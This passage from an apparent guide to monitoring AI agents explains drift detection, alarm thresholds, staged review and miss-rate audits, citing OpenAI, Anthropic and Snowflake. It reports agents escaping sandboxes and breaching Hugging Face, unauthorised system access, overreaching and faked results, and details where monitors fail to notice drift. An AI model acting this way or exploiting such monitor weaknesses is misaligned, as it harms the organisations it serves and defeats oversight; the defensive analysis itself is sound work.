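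Rath simulated 847 workflows, using software that imitated the behaviour of models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions and don't show how often real agents drift. Some of the findings are also partly circular. Drifting systems needed about three times as much human intervention, but human intervention is one of the index's measures of drift.

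Averaging can also hide a serious change in one measure, because each measure counts for at most 10% of the index. If the agents completely abandoned their roles while everything else stayed the same, the index would fall by only about 0.08. The simulated systems started at about 0.94, so they would still be well above the alarm level. The 12 measures are worth recording, but the wholesaler should set a separate alarm for each one it cares about.

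Hafez and colleagues used real conversations for their structural measure, which asks how much each message helps to determine the next one. For an agent, S is the prompt it received, A is its reply, and S′ is the prompt that comes next:

contribution = I(A; S′ | S) / H(S′ | S)

The reply's contribution is the share of uncertainty about the next prompt that the reply removes, given that the previous prompt is already known. If there are four bits of uncertainty before the reply and three afterwards, the contribution is 25%. A fall in the contribution over time could mean that some part of the system is losing or not using the agent's output.

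The researchers analysed 58 conversations between a person and a language model, eight between models, and 2,171 between people playing a game. When they replaced each message with one from another turn, the measured contribution fell by 87% to 92%, so the measure depends on which reply belongs to which prompt. But it gave a clear result for the model's side in only 25 of the 58 human–model conversations, all of which came from one person.

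They didn't test an alarm threshold, a false alarm rate or how quickly the measure detects a change. They also point out that a system can be structurally coherent while doing the wrong task. A bookkeeping agent that corrected the ledger after every mismatch would be responding very closely to its inputs.

The evidence doesn't support using either measure as an alarm. An independent team could test both on recordings of real agents, with known faults introduced at known times. Until someone does, simple counts tracked with a CUSUM are easier to justify, and when one raises an alarm, the wholesaler can see which behaviour changed.

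### When the model itself changes

The agent can also change because the company hosting its model has altered or replaced the model. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues write in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* that deployed systems routinely switch models partway through a conversation because of upgrades, routing between providers and fallbacks. They built a benchmark in which one model handles the early turns and another handles the last turn, and they compare the result with a conversation that had no switch.

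*Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats the detection of such changes as a two-sample test. The question is whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model with the same settings. The user doesn't need access to the model's internals. One way to do this is:

1. While the agent is working well, send the model a fixed set of prompts many times and save the answers.
2. Later, send the same prompts with the same settings and collect new answers.
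3. Measure how much the two sets differ, for example in how often each answer appears.
4. Mix the old and new answers to each prompt, split them at random into two sets, and measure the difference again. Repeat this thousands of times.
5. Report a change if the real difference is larger than 95% of the random ones.

Suppose one prompt asks which payment settled invoice 143, which has a smudged reference number. The model at first named the payment of 3 March in 70 out of 100 answers, but now does so in only 50 out of 100. If all 200 answers were pooled and split at random into two sets of 100, a gap that large would appear less than 1% of the time, so the model has probably changed. With only ten answers in each set, a fall from seven to five could easily happen by chance.

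The researchers compared candidate tests on one million answers from five models. The data included versions compressed to save computing power, watermarked versions, and versions served by different providers.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) later used the method to look for deliberate substitution in shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It applied the test to eight model configurations from three of these services, along with a separate method that tries to identify a model from its answers. At one service, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both gave answers to mathematics and science questions that were statistically distinguishable from the official models' answers. The two methods broadly agreed.

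The paper also warns against treating a pass as proof that the model is unchanged, because the test covers only the sampled questions. A model could answer short questions as before but behave differently after 800 tool calls. The wholesaler should include in the test prompts from late in real runs, along with the history the agent would have by then.

A test can fail even when the agent hasn't drifted from its task. The provider may have made a harmless technical change, or even an improvement, and if the wholesaler tests every week at the 5% level, it should expect two or three false alarms a year when nothing has changed. The next step after an alarm is to rerun the agent on copies of past invoices with known answers and check both its list and its tool calls.

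The same rerun is useful before a planned update. If the old and new models process the same invoices, any difference beyond the usual variation between runs comes from the model. The wholesaler can then check those runs by hand and set a baseline for the new model.

### Changes that mislead the monitor

Most of these signals also change when the agent's work changes. In December the wholesaler might get twice as many late invoices, or a new supplier might use three different names. The bookkeeping agent would then open more contact files, and CUSUM would raise an alarm even though the agent was handling its work the same way as before.

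Counting unlisted reads per mismatch, as in a peer comparison, removes some of this effect. Including a fixed set of old invoices every week is more reliable. If the agent's behaviour changes on the new invoices but not on the old ones, a change in the workload is the more likely cause. The old invoices can't reveal drift that occurs only on new kinds of work, though, so the wholesaler should still check some of the new runs after an alarm.

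The monitor can change too. Anthropic revised the rules of its auto mode classifier during 2026, and a revision like that could suddenly raise or lower the number of off-scope flags. Running the old and new versions of the monitor on the same stored trajectories would show how much of the change in flag count comes from the revision.

Text similarity has a different weakness. The monitor uses the same technique as MELON to measure how close the agent's description of a step is to the assigned task. "Checked the payment for invoice 112 against the ledger" and "corrected the payment for invoice 112 in the ledger" use almost the same words, so they will probably get similar scores even though only one of those actions is allowed. A similarity score might flag an agent that started writing marketing copy, but an agent that drifts while still talking about invoices and payments could pass for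 months. Similarity also measures only what the agent writes about its actions, so it should never replace counts of what the agent did.

Some monitors update their baseline automatically to cope with changing workloads, which can hide gradual drift. Suppose the bookkeeping agent's unlisted reads rise by 0.1 per run, doubling from 20 to 40 over 200 runs. If the baseline is always the average of the last 20 runs, it rises too, and each new run is on average only about one file above it. That is a quarter of a standard deviation, less than the allowance of 0.5 that CUSUM subtracts each run, so the total keeps falling back towards zero. With the original baseline, CUSUM would typically raise an alarm within about 40 runs.

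The wholesaler should therefore keep the original baseline until someone has checked a sample of recent runs and accepted the new behaviour. It should also compare each new baseline with the first one, because a reviewer who approves a small increase every few months can let slow drift into the baseline just as an automatic update does.

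## Setting the alarm threshold and reviewing alarms

Agents rarely leave their assigned tasks in everyday work, so even an accurate monitor may raise far more false alarms than real ones. The same problem arises in intrusion detection, the practice of searching activity on a computer system for signs of an attacker. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in such a system's performance, contrary to what people had thought.

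The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a positive result. Axelsson (2000) explains it with a medical test that is 99% accurate, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, the test identifies 99 of the 100 who are ill but also gives a positive result to 9,999 of the 999,900 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

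### From error rates to precision

The same calculation gives a monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that are real. If b is the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate:

precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

The numerator is the share of all actions that are off-task and trigger an alarm. The denominator is that share plus the share of all actions that are acceptable but still trigger an alarm.

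Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, of which 100 are off-task. Its monitor catches 83% of off-task actions and wrongly flags 0.4% of acceptable ones, the rates Anthropic measured for auto mode in March. The monitor then catches 83 off-task actions and raises about 4,000 false alarms, so about 2% of its alarms are real.

The 100 off-task actions are an assumption. This is how the same monitor would do at other base rates:

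| Off-task actions per million | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (1 in 100) | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1,000 (1 in 1,000) | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 100 (1 in 10,000) | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 10 (1 in 100,000) | 8 | 4,000 | 0.2% |

Catching more off-task actions would barely improve precision. If the monitor caught all 100 in the third row, its precision would rise only to 2.4%. For half of its alarms to be real, the monitor would have to flag no more than about one in 12,000 acceptable actions. A rate that low would also be hard to confirm, because a test the size of Anthropic's, which used 10,000 real tool calls, would produce less than one false alarm on average.

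Comparing the ledger before and after a run almost never raises a false alarm if nobody else was using the ledger. This is a good reason to use a fixed rule wherever the task allows one, and to keep judge models for questions that no rule can answer.

### How many runs have a false alarm

Suppose a monitor has a false alarm rate of 0.4% per checked action and its errors are independent. In a run with 200 checked actions, all of them acceptable, the chance of no false alarms is 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 45%, so the chance of at least one is about 55%.

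The errors probably aren't independent. If a judge model misinterprets part of the wholesaler's request, it may flag every action that depends on that part. The average would still be 0.8 false alarms per run, but fewer runs would have any. If false alarms always came in groups of four, for example, only about 18% of runs would have them.

Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a payroll software company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, and it takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false alarms alone could produce the same figure. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, independently of one another, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions would include a block even if the agents never did anything wrong. Someone would have to read the blocked actions to know which explanation is right.

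### What a miss costs and what an interruption costs

Lowering a monitor's alarm threshold catches more off-task actions but also interrupts more acceptable ones.

The right threshold depends on the cost of each. Let c be the cost of checking one alarm, and L the loss that the check would prevent if the action is off-task. If p is the probability that it is off-task, raising the alarm is worthwhile when:

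p × L > c, or p > c/L

Suppose a check takes the wholesaler's bookkeeper a few minutes and costs $2. An unnoticed change to the ledger costs $400 to find and repair at the end of the year, so an alarm is worthwhile if there is more than a 0.5% chance that the agent is making one. Opening a contact file without good reason might do $4 worth of harm, mostly through wasted computing and loss of privacy, so an alarm for that is worthwhile only if the probability exceeds 50%. A single threshold for both would either raise too many alarms about contact files or miss ledger edits worth checking.

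The formula requires a probability, and a monitor's score usually isn't one. If a probe trained on equal numbers of off-task and acceptable actions gives an action a score of 0.93, the odds that the action is off-task would be about 13 to 1 on data like the training set. If only one in 100 of the wholesaler's actions is off-task, the odds fall to about 13 to 99, a probability of 12%. If one in 10,000 is, the probability is only 0.13%. For a possible ledger edit, the score would justify an alarm at 12% but not at 0.13%.

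Often the choice is between two settings with known error rates. At the error rates Anthropic measured in March, the first stage of auto mode's classifier, used alone on the million actions above, would catch ten more off-task actions than both stages together. It would also raise 81,000 more false alarms, or about 8,000 for each extra catch. If a person spent two minutes reviewing each false alarm, one extra catch would take over 250 hours. That might be reasonable for an action that could destroy a company's records, but it is hard to justify for one that would only misplace a file.

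False alarms also do harm beyond the minutes of work they take up. A lecture from UT Austin's *Intrusion Detection* notes that an undetected attack might be severe, but that people may disable or ignore a system that often raises false alarms. Something similar happened with Claude Code's permission prompts, most of which concern harmless commands. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used the mode that skips the prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Those users may still have wanted protection from a dangerous command.

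### Passing alarms through several stages

Checking 8,000 false alarms takes people much less time if a program does most of it. In a staged review, a monitor that uses little compute reads everything. Each later stage reads only what the previous stage flagged, so it can put more time or compute into each case.

Here is an invented example that starts from the same million actions. Each of three stages passes on 90% of the off-task actions it receives. The first passes on 5% of the acceptable ones, the second 5% and the third 2%:

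| | Off-task actions | Acceptable actions | Share off-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the first stage | 90 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| After the second | 81 | 2,500 | 3% |
| After the third | 73 | 50 | 59% |

A person at the end would receive about 123 alarms instead of tens of thousands, and most would be real. If the second stage costs one cent per action, the total would be about $500, compared with $10,000 if it read every action.

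Combining stages increases misses, as it does with auto mode's two stages. Each stage here misses only 10% of the off-task actions, but together they miss 27%, so it makes sense to set the first threshold low.

Real stages would also do worse than these figures, because the acceptable actions that the first stage flags are the ones that look most suspicious, which makes them harder for the next stage to clear. If all the stages use similar models to read the same transcript, they may also make the same mistakes, like the agents that voted together. A later stage is more useful if it reads different evidence.

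### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a system of this kind for monitoring the company's own agents. According to NDTV Profit, it works as follows:

1. Activation probes scan the model's internal state. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts the false alarms that result. It also passes on a random 5% of the activity they don't flag.
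2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls, and looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events. It can read transcripts from before a context compaction, check what an evaluation was for, and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence.
4. For sensitive work, such as training runs and evaluations, a further investigation compares the transcript with network logs, other system records and information from past incidents.
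5. A human responder reviews the evidence and contains the incident. High-priority security alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes, and some critical ones pause the work automatically.

The fourth step is useful because network logs don't depend on the agent's own account. If a transcript leaves it unclear whether a connection to an outside server succeeded, the log will usually show whether it did. In the wholesaler's case, the ledger's change history can similarly show whether an edit flagged by a judge model was made.

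OpenAI also uses separate investigators for security and for alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that may need immediate action, such as an agent that has left its sandbox. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if nothing is at risk, and alignment reviewers compare reports to find recurring patterns. This lets one system weigh false alarms against missed incidents differently for each purpose. A single report of an agent exaggerating how much work it has done probably doesn't need an immediate response, but a hundred such reports could reveal a fault in the model.

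The random 5% is a precaution against kinds of misbehaviour that the probes can't recognise. OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). In the invented example, such a sample would send about 47,500 more actions to the second stage, nearly doubling its work, and would include on average only 0.5 of the ten off-task actions that the first stage missed. This is an inefficient way to catch individual actions. It is more useful for discovering a type of miss that keeps recurring, because after 14 occurrences the sample is more likely than not to include at least one.

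Problems take much longer to discover when far less traffic is sampled. Anthropic checks some of its traffic only through a 0.2% sample, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). That traffic included the cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models accessed real systems without authorisation. At a 0.2% sampling rate, a behaviour must occur 347 times to have a 50% chance of appearing in the sample.

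OpenAI sends internal Codex traffic and activity from the training of its most advanced models straight to the reviewer model, without using the probes first. The reviewer model checks this activity at the end of each turn and whenever the agent compacts its context. An agent may work for hours within a single turn, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, according to NDTV Profit.

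### From one reviewer to several

OpenAI disclosed a simpler system in March. According to Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed the tool use and reasoning of internal coding agents after their sessions ended and sent suspicious cases to people. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that the monitor had reviewed tens of millions of trajectories and flagged problems within 30 minutes.

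The monitor reportedly raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, which would be at most one per 10,000 trajectories. A small team could read that many alerts. But the low count could mean that the agents seldom misbehaved, that the monitor missed most of their misbehavior, or that OpenAI set a high threshold for moderate severity.

The October system checks earlier and investigates more before alerting a person. That should allow a lower first threshold, since the investigating agent can dismiss many false alarms. Diario TI points out that OpenAI published no detection rates, which makes it hard to judge from outside how well this works.

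OpenAI says false alarms still prevent it from keeping urgent alerts on around the clock for all its work. Responders can be alerted at any hour only about the training of its most advanced models. Alerts for other traffic go out only during working hours, except for internal Codex traffic, where they are switched off.

These restrictions can matter more than the monitor's speed. In September, an agent reached the internet from a training run. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the case three minutes later. If responders saw alerts only during working hours, an alert raised at 7 p.m. on a Friday would go unseen for 62 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday.

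OpenAI is building a safeguard that would pause the work if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. A false alarm at night would then waste some computing time, but nobody would have to wake up to deal with it. The wholesaler could use the same rule, because a bookkeeping run that stops on Friday evening can usually wait until Monday. The rule would be a poor one for an agent doing a task that is unsafe to stop halfway, such as transferring records between two databases.

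For some customers, OpenAI runs an adapted version that can pause a conversation and show the user what it found. It does not routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's own reviewers. Business customers can have the alerts sent to their security teams, but then they need someone who can tell whether an alert is real.

### What 610 flagged sessions contained

Snowflake, a data storage and analysis company, has published an unusually detailed account of how it reviewed alarms. It examined 610 internal sessions flagged by its detector, which reads whole agent trajectories. For each session, reviewers looked at the original request, the agent's actions, any evidence of authorisation and the outcome.

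Of 610 detections, 21 were confirmed, two were marked as candidates, and 26 needed more context. The other 561 were authorised engineering or security work. Precision was therefore 3.4% counting only the confirmed cases, or 8.0% if all 28 unresolved cases prove to be real.

Most of the false alarms came from legitimate work that looked risky, such as checking permissions, troubleshooting a system or reviewing its defences. To tell this work from the real cases, reviewers needed to know who had set the objective and whether that person was allowed to set it. They couldn't tell from the technique or the model's stated confidence.

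The detector targets people who use agents for cyber misuse, so these figures do not measure its precision at detecting drift. Snowflake stresses that it is not a general-purpose misalignment detector. Some of the confirmed cases involved agents that exceeded their request, but Snowflake does not report how many. It also does not present the results as the detector's accuracy in production. The detector selected all 610 sessions, so the results give no information about cases it missed.

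Snowflake, which plans to sell the detector as part of a product, also describes a two-stage version that covers both misuse and agents that overreach. A small model screens each trajectory, and a reasoning model then assesses the flagged ones with added context, such as the person's role and permissions. Snowflake tested this version on about 12,000 trajectories from its engineers, and it flagged three people. In one case, an agent really had overreached by stopping a process for every user of a shared workspace. The other two people were doing software development that resembled network mapping.

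Snowflake also ran the detector on about 6,000 sessions from the company's security testers. It at first found potentially risky activity by every tester, but issued no alerts after it took account of what they were authorised to test. This greatly reduced noise, but the result would be more reassuring if some of the sessions had contained an agent that went beyond the authorised tests, since a detector that ignored anyone labelled a security tester would also have issued no alerts.

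In daily use, the two-stage version processes about 18,000 trajectories and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or up to 36 a day. At ten minutes each, reading them could take up to six hours. A large company could manage that, but it would be a full-time job at the wholesaler.

Snowflake's procedure has two other features worth copying. Reviewers have to give a reason for each decision, and nobody can later overwrite it. If the detector crashes or returns an unreadable answer, the session stays in the queue as a failure instead of counting as harmless. Otherwise, a monitor that had stopped working would appear to have a false alarm rate of zero.

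### How well people catch dangerous actions

In a staged system, a person does the final review, and people are not very reliable at this work. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) rejected the planted dangerous command when it appeared among the permission prompts they were approving.

Testers also paid less attention as sessions went on. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's results didn't change with session length.

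Anthropic was testing its own product, and the comparison supported its decision to make auto mode the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command than a programmer with months of work at risk. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and may have concentrated on finishing the coding task. The 13.6% is therefore a doubtful estimate of how programmers behave on their own projects. The decline within sessions probably generalizes better, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed in other ways from those who saw the command early.

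The study also shows that a person may add little to a classifier. Auto mode blocked 937 commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked six that auto mode allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 if either could block a command. Asking people to approve every step would therefore have added an improvement of about half a percentage point.

Anthropic also found a difference in ordinary use. Among sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the severity. Users chose their own mode, so people who did riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but its size could have other causes.

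Users are more critical when a decision is larger and comes less often. They approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Some of those rejections will be because the user prefers a different design. But someone who has read and changed a plan has thought about what the agent is about to do, which is less likely at the fortieth request to run a command.

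### Fewer alarms, with better evidence

The threshold should be higher if reviewers miss real cases. Let r be the share of real alarms that a reviewer recognises. A real alarm prevents an average loss of r × L, so raising an alarm is worthwhile when p > c/(rL). If the reviewer recognised the same share of real alarms as Anthropic's testers, the bookkeeper's threshold for a possible ledger edit would rise from 0.5% to about 3.7%.

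Lowering the threshold can also reduce r, because it makes the queue longer. Suppose a strict setting produces 40 alarms a day, four of them real, while a sensitive one produces 400, five of them real. If the reviewer recognises 17% of the real cases among the first 50 alarms each day and 5% after that, they will catch about seven real cases in ten days with the strict setting but only about three with the sensitive one, even though the monitor flags more real cases. The 17% and 5% rates come from a different task, but the example shows why a monitor's miss rate isn't enough to choose a threshold.

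Grouping alarms that have the same cause can shorten the queue. If the bookkeeping agent opens 20 contact files to compare suppliers' names, the bookkeeper needs only one alarm listing all 20. The monitor should still raise a separate alarm if the next file is a staff record, because the approval for contact files doesn't cover it.

The alarm should also contain what the reviewer needs to decide. For the edit to invoice 112, that means the instruction to change nothing, the exact command, and the ledger entry before and after it. The agent's explanation can follow, but a reviewer who reads it first may accept it as readily as a judge model would. Snowflake's results suggest also including evidence of authorisation, because its absence made so many legitimate sessions look suspicious.

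When the bookkeeper dismisses an alarm, the wholesaler may want to stop others like it. For example, the monitor might keep flagging the agent for replacing its own draft on the shared drive. An exception for that one document would stop these alarms, while an exception for all overwrites on the drive would also stop alarms when the agent overwrites the wholesaler's contracts. Each exception should have a record of who approved it and an expiry date, so that the alarms return if nobody renews it.

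The wholesaler can also test whether the bookkeeper notices a known off-task action by occasionally adding one to the alarms, using a copy of the ledger. If the bookkeeper catches nine out of ten on Monday morning but only three out of ten on Friday afternoon, shortening the queue of alarms would probably help more than making the monitor more sensitive.

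## Measuring what the monitor catches and misses

False alarms are easy to count because the wholesaler's bookkeeper decides whether each alarm they review was real. Nobody reviews the actions that the monitor let through, which include its misses. In the first example, the monitor flagged 28 of 1,000 tool calls. The bookkeeper could count the false alarms by reading those 28 calls, but would have to read the other 972 to find the two ledger edits that the monitor missed.

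The miss rate is also harder to calculate. The wholesaler can estimate the false alarm rate by dividing the number of false alarms by the total number of actions, because nearly all actions are acceptable. But it would have to divide the number of misses by the number of off-task actions, and it doesn't know how many there were. Suppose a monitor catches 83 off-task actions in a million. Its miss rate is 17% if it missed 17 others and 50% if it missed 83, but the reviewers would see the same alarms in both cases.

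To estimate misses, someone has to find or create off-task actions without relying on the monitor's alarms.

### Real cases that people noticed

The most direct test is to collect real off-task actions, run the monitor on them and count how many it lets through. Anthropic did this with 52 overeager actions, and auto mode missed nine, or 17%.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. At a true rate of 9%, nine or more misses would occur only about 4% of the time, and at 30%, nine or fewer would occur about 3% of the time. Narrowing the range to three percentage points either side of 17% would take about 600 cases. Even if the monitor had caught all 52 cases, its true miss rate could still be over 5%.

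These ranges account only for random sampling error. They are calculated as if the cases were a random sample of all overeager actions, but a case can enter such a collection only if somebody noticed it. If the monitor tends to miss the same inconspicuous actions that people miss, its true miss rate is higher than the measured rate.

The same problem affects a claim by OpenAI, whose monitor reportedly flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* objects that this means little if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour. (GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.)

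Suppose, for example, that agents misbehave in 100 sessions, obviously in 60 and subtly in 40. The monitor catches all 60 obvious cases and 10 of the subtle ones. Employees report 20 cases, all obvious. Judged only by those reports, the monitor would seem to catch every case, but it missed 30 of the 100.

Employee reports are still worth checking, because a monitor that missed something an employee reported would have an obvious fault. The reports would be better evidence if some employees had closely reviewed randomly chosen sessions instead of reporting only what they happened to notice.

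### Finding errors in labelled logs

Researchers have also published collections of agent logs with expert labels for testing judge models. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù and Kazemnejad, 2025) contains 1,302 runs by web agents based on four models. An expert reviewed each run and recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it caused side effects and whether it repeated itself. The runs came from five benchmarks, and when the researchers tested 12 judge models, no judge did best on all five.

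They also found that the fixed rules in common benchmarks tend to under-report success. If the wholesaler used such a rule to label its test runs, it would label some good runs as failures. A monitor that correctly passed those runs would then appear to have missed failures.

*TRAIL* (2025) sets the harder task of finding each error within a log. It contains 148 logs with 841 marked errors, or almost six per log. The errors fall into more than 20 types, including planning mistakes, misuse of tools and violations of instructions. The labels give each error's location, evidence and severity.

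The best model in the original tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 11%, but that result is from May 2025 and is weak evidence of how current models would perform. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) has since used the same logs to test a newer method, with separate scores for finding where an error is, identifying its type, and doing both at once. It also notes that the logs from coding tasks are markedly longer than those from research tasks and contain more tool calls.

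A monitor can score low on TRAIL and still flag a bad run. If the bookkeeping agent edits the ledger at call 560 and the judge flags call 557, the location is wrong but the wholesaler still gets a useful alarm. The location matters more when somebody has to work out what went wrong or undo it.

### Planted failures

Real cases are scarce, so developers also plant failures and check whether the monitor flags them. The wholesaler could take the log of a good run, insert an edit to the ledger, and give the altered log to the monitor. The wholesaler knows what it planted, so it can count the misses, and it can plant as many failures as it wants.

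The larger number of generated attempts makes the estimate more precise. Auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 generated attempts to send data out, which is compatible with a true miss rate between about 4.4% and 7.3%. But this estimate applies to real attempts only if they are similar to the generated ones.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes rules for making planted failures realistic. The researchers added instructions to get agents to misbehave, for example by using leaked information, then removed those instructions from the transcript so the model checking it couldn't use them as a clue. They made up to three versions of each violation, varying details such as how directly they encouraged the agent to misbehave, and changed the original task as little as possible.

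The paper also gives a real case of the target behaviour. An agent couldn't run the code to produce a table of results, so it downloaded the finished tables instead. This is a more useful model for a planted failure than an agent that suddenly deletes a database, because it begins with an ordinary obstacle.

The measured miss rate also depends on the mix of planted failures. Suppose the wholesaler's monitor misses 2% of direct edits to the ledger and 60% of edits made through a bulk import. If half the planted failures are bulk imports, the measured miss rate is 31%. If bulk imports make up a tenth of real failures, the true rate is about 8%. The wholesaler should report a separate rate for each type, and combine them only when it can roughly estimate how common each type is.

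The improved auto mode classifier missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research inserted into real coding sessions. Anthropic likewise says that these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and that readers should not take 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

Apollo's retest also shows why a developer should count new misses as well as new catches. On the attacks that Apollo had kept secret, the improved classifier caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. If the original had missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, the improved classifier would catch about 60 of those but miss about 18 of the other 880, for a total of about 78 misses.

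Planted failures are better for comparing monitors than for estimating real miss rates, because every monitor can read the same transcripts. According to Diario TI, OpenAI found that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on two related models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that part of the difference came from optimising the monitoring prompt for Sol.

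### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

A developer can also replay the record of a real incident to see whether the current monitor would have raised an alarm. OpenAI did this with the activity from July's attack on Hugging Face. In the replay, its expanded system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems, Business Today reports.

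In July, the monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't running on the evaluations where the attack began, so there was no warning. OpenAI believes a warning "would have given our responders time to interrupt the activity" before the models reached outside services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

The replay is good evidence that OpenAI's system can now detect this incident, and OpenAI can repeat the test after every change to check that the system still does. It is much weaker evidence that the system would detect new incidents, for several reasons.

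OpenAI knew what had happened before it ran the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, had already claimed that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. A team that has spent weeks studying an attack will know which warning signs to look for and may unintentionally choose prompts and thresholds that suit that attack, but the next incident may have different signs.

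Replaying one incident tests a monitor on a very small sample. A monitor that misses half of all such incidents has a 50% chance of passing a single replay. Incidents involving many agents are also easier to detect, because each agent is another chance for an alarm. If a monitor had only a 5% chance of catching each agent, and those chances were independent, it would catch at least one of 50 agents 92% of the time but miss a lone agent 95% of the time.

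The replay also tests only whether the system sends an alert, and people can ignore alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach. Responders who know they are watching a replay of a famous incident won't make the same mistake, so the replay doesn't test how they would respond to a real alert.

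Diario TI notes that OpenAI carried out the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation. An outside group could strengthen the test by keeping several incidents secret from the monitor's developers. Developers can also test the monitor on each new incident before using that incident to improve it. The wholesaler, for example, could save the current version of its monitor and test it on the next bad run before changing any rules.

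Live detections avoid the problem of hindsight. In September, for example, OpenAI detected an agent that had reached the internet from a training run. But the public knows about that case partly because the monitor caught it. A similar case that went unnoticed would not be on the record, so a list of successful detections can't provide a miss rate.

### Auditing work that nobody flagged

A random audit looks for misses among the actions the monitor let through. Unlike the other tests, it uses real work and doesn't depend on anyone having noticed a problem or invented one. OpenAI audits current internal traffic as one way to evaluate its monitors.

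In the earlier example, the company's agents take a million actions, of which 100 are off-task. The monitor catches 83 of these and misses 17. If an auditor reads a random 5% of the unflagged actions, the chance of finding none of the 17 is 0.95¹⁷, or about 42%.

To estimate the total number of misses, the auditor multiplies the number found by 20, because the sample is one-twentieth of the unflagged work. The estimated miss rate is that total divided by itself plus the 83 actions the monitor caught. These are the possible results:

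| Misses the audit finds | Chance of this result | Estimated total misses | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 37% | 20 | 19% |
| 2 | 16% | 40 | 33% |
| 3 or more | 5% | 60 or more | 42% or more |

The true miss rate is 17%, but the audit's most likely estimate is zero, so an audit that finds no missed actions is only weak evidence that the miss rate is low. Even if the monitor had missed 58 actions, a miss rate of about 41%, a 5% sample would still have a one in 20 chance of including none of them.

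The table also assumes that the auditor recognises every off-task action. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding none of the 17 rises to 65%. People did much worse than that in Anthropic's study of permission prompts, although an auditor would have more time and know what to look for.

Auditors can also wrongly label acceptable actions as off-task. The 5% sample contains almost 50,000 actions. An auditor who mislabelled one in 1,000 of them would report about 50 false misses, compared with an average of 0.85 real ones. Someone has to confirm each reported miss against the task and the log before it goes into the estimate.

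The company can find many more misses with the same effort by sampling risky actions more often. Suppose 20,000 of the actions write, delete or send something, and 12 of the 17 misses are among them. If the auditor read half of those actions and 4% of the rest, or about 49,000 actions in total, they would find about six misses on average. To estimate the total number of misses, they would multiply the number found among the risky actions by two and the number found among the others by 25.

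The easiest audit for the wholesaler is to compare the ledger before and after every run. Any difference the monitor didn't flag is a miss. The bookkeeper could also read a few runs in full each month. This gives less precise estimates than reading the same number of calls picked separately, because misses tend to cluster within runs. But slow drift, such as the detour to the staff records, is easier to spot in a full run than in isolated calls.

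### Looking for unknown failures

A random audit is inefficient when failures are rare, and planted failures include only the kinds someone has thought of. Developers can also use models to search for failures, either in records of real use or in tasks made for the purpose.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a search of ChatGPT conversations for users who became more frustrated or upset. Judge models assessed whether the assistant had caused this, then grouped similar problems. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for model behavior.

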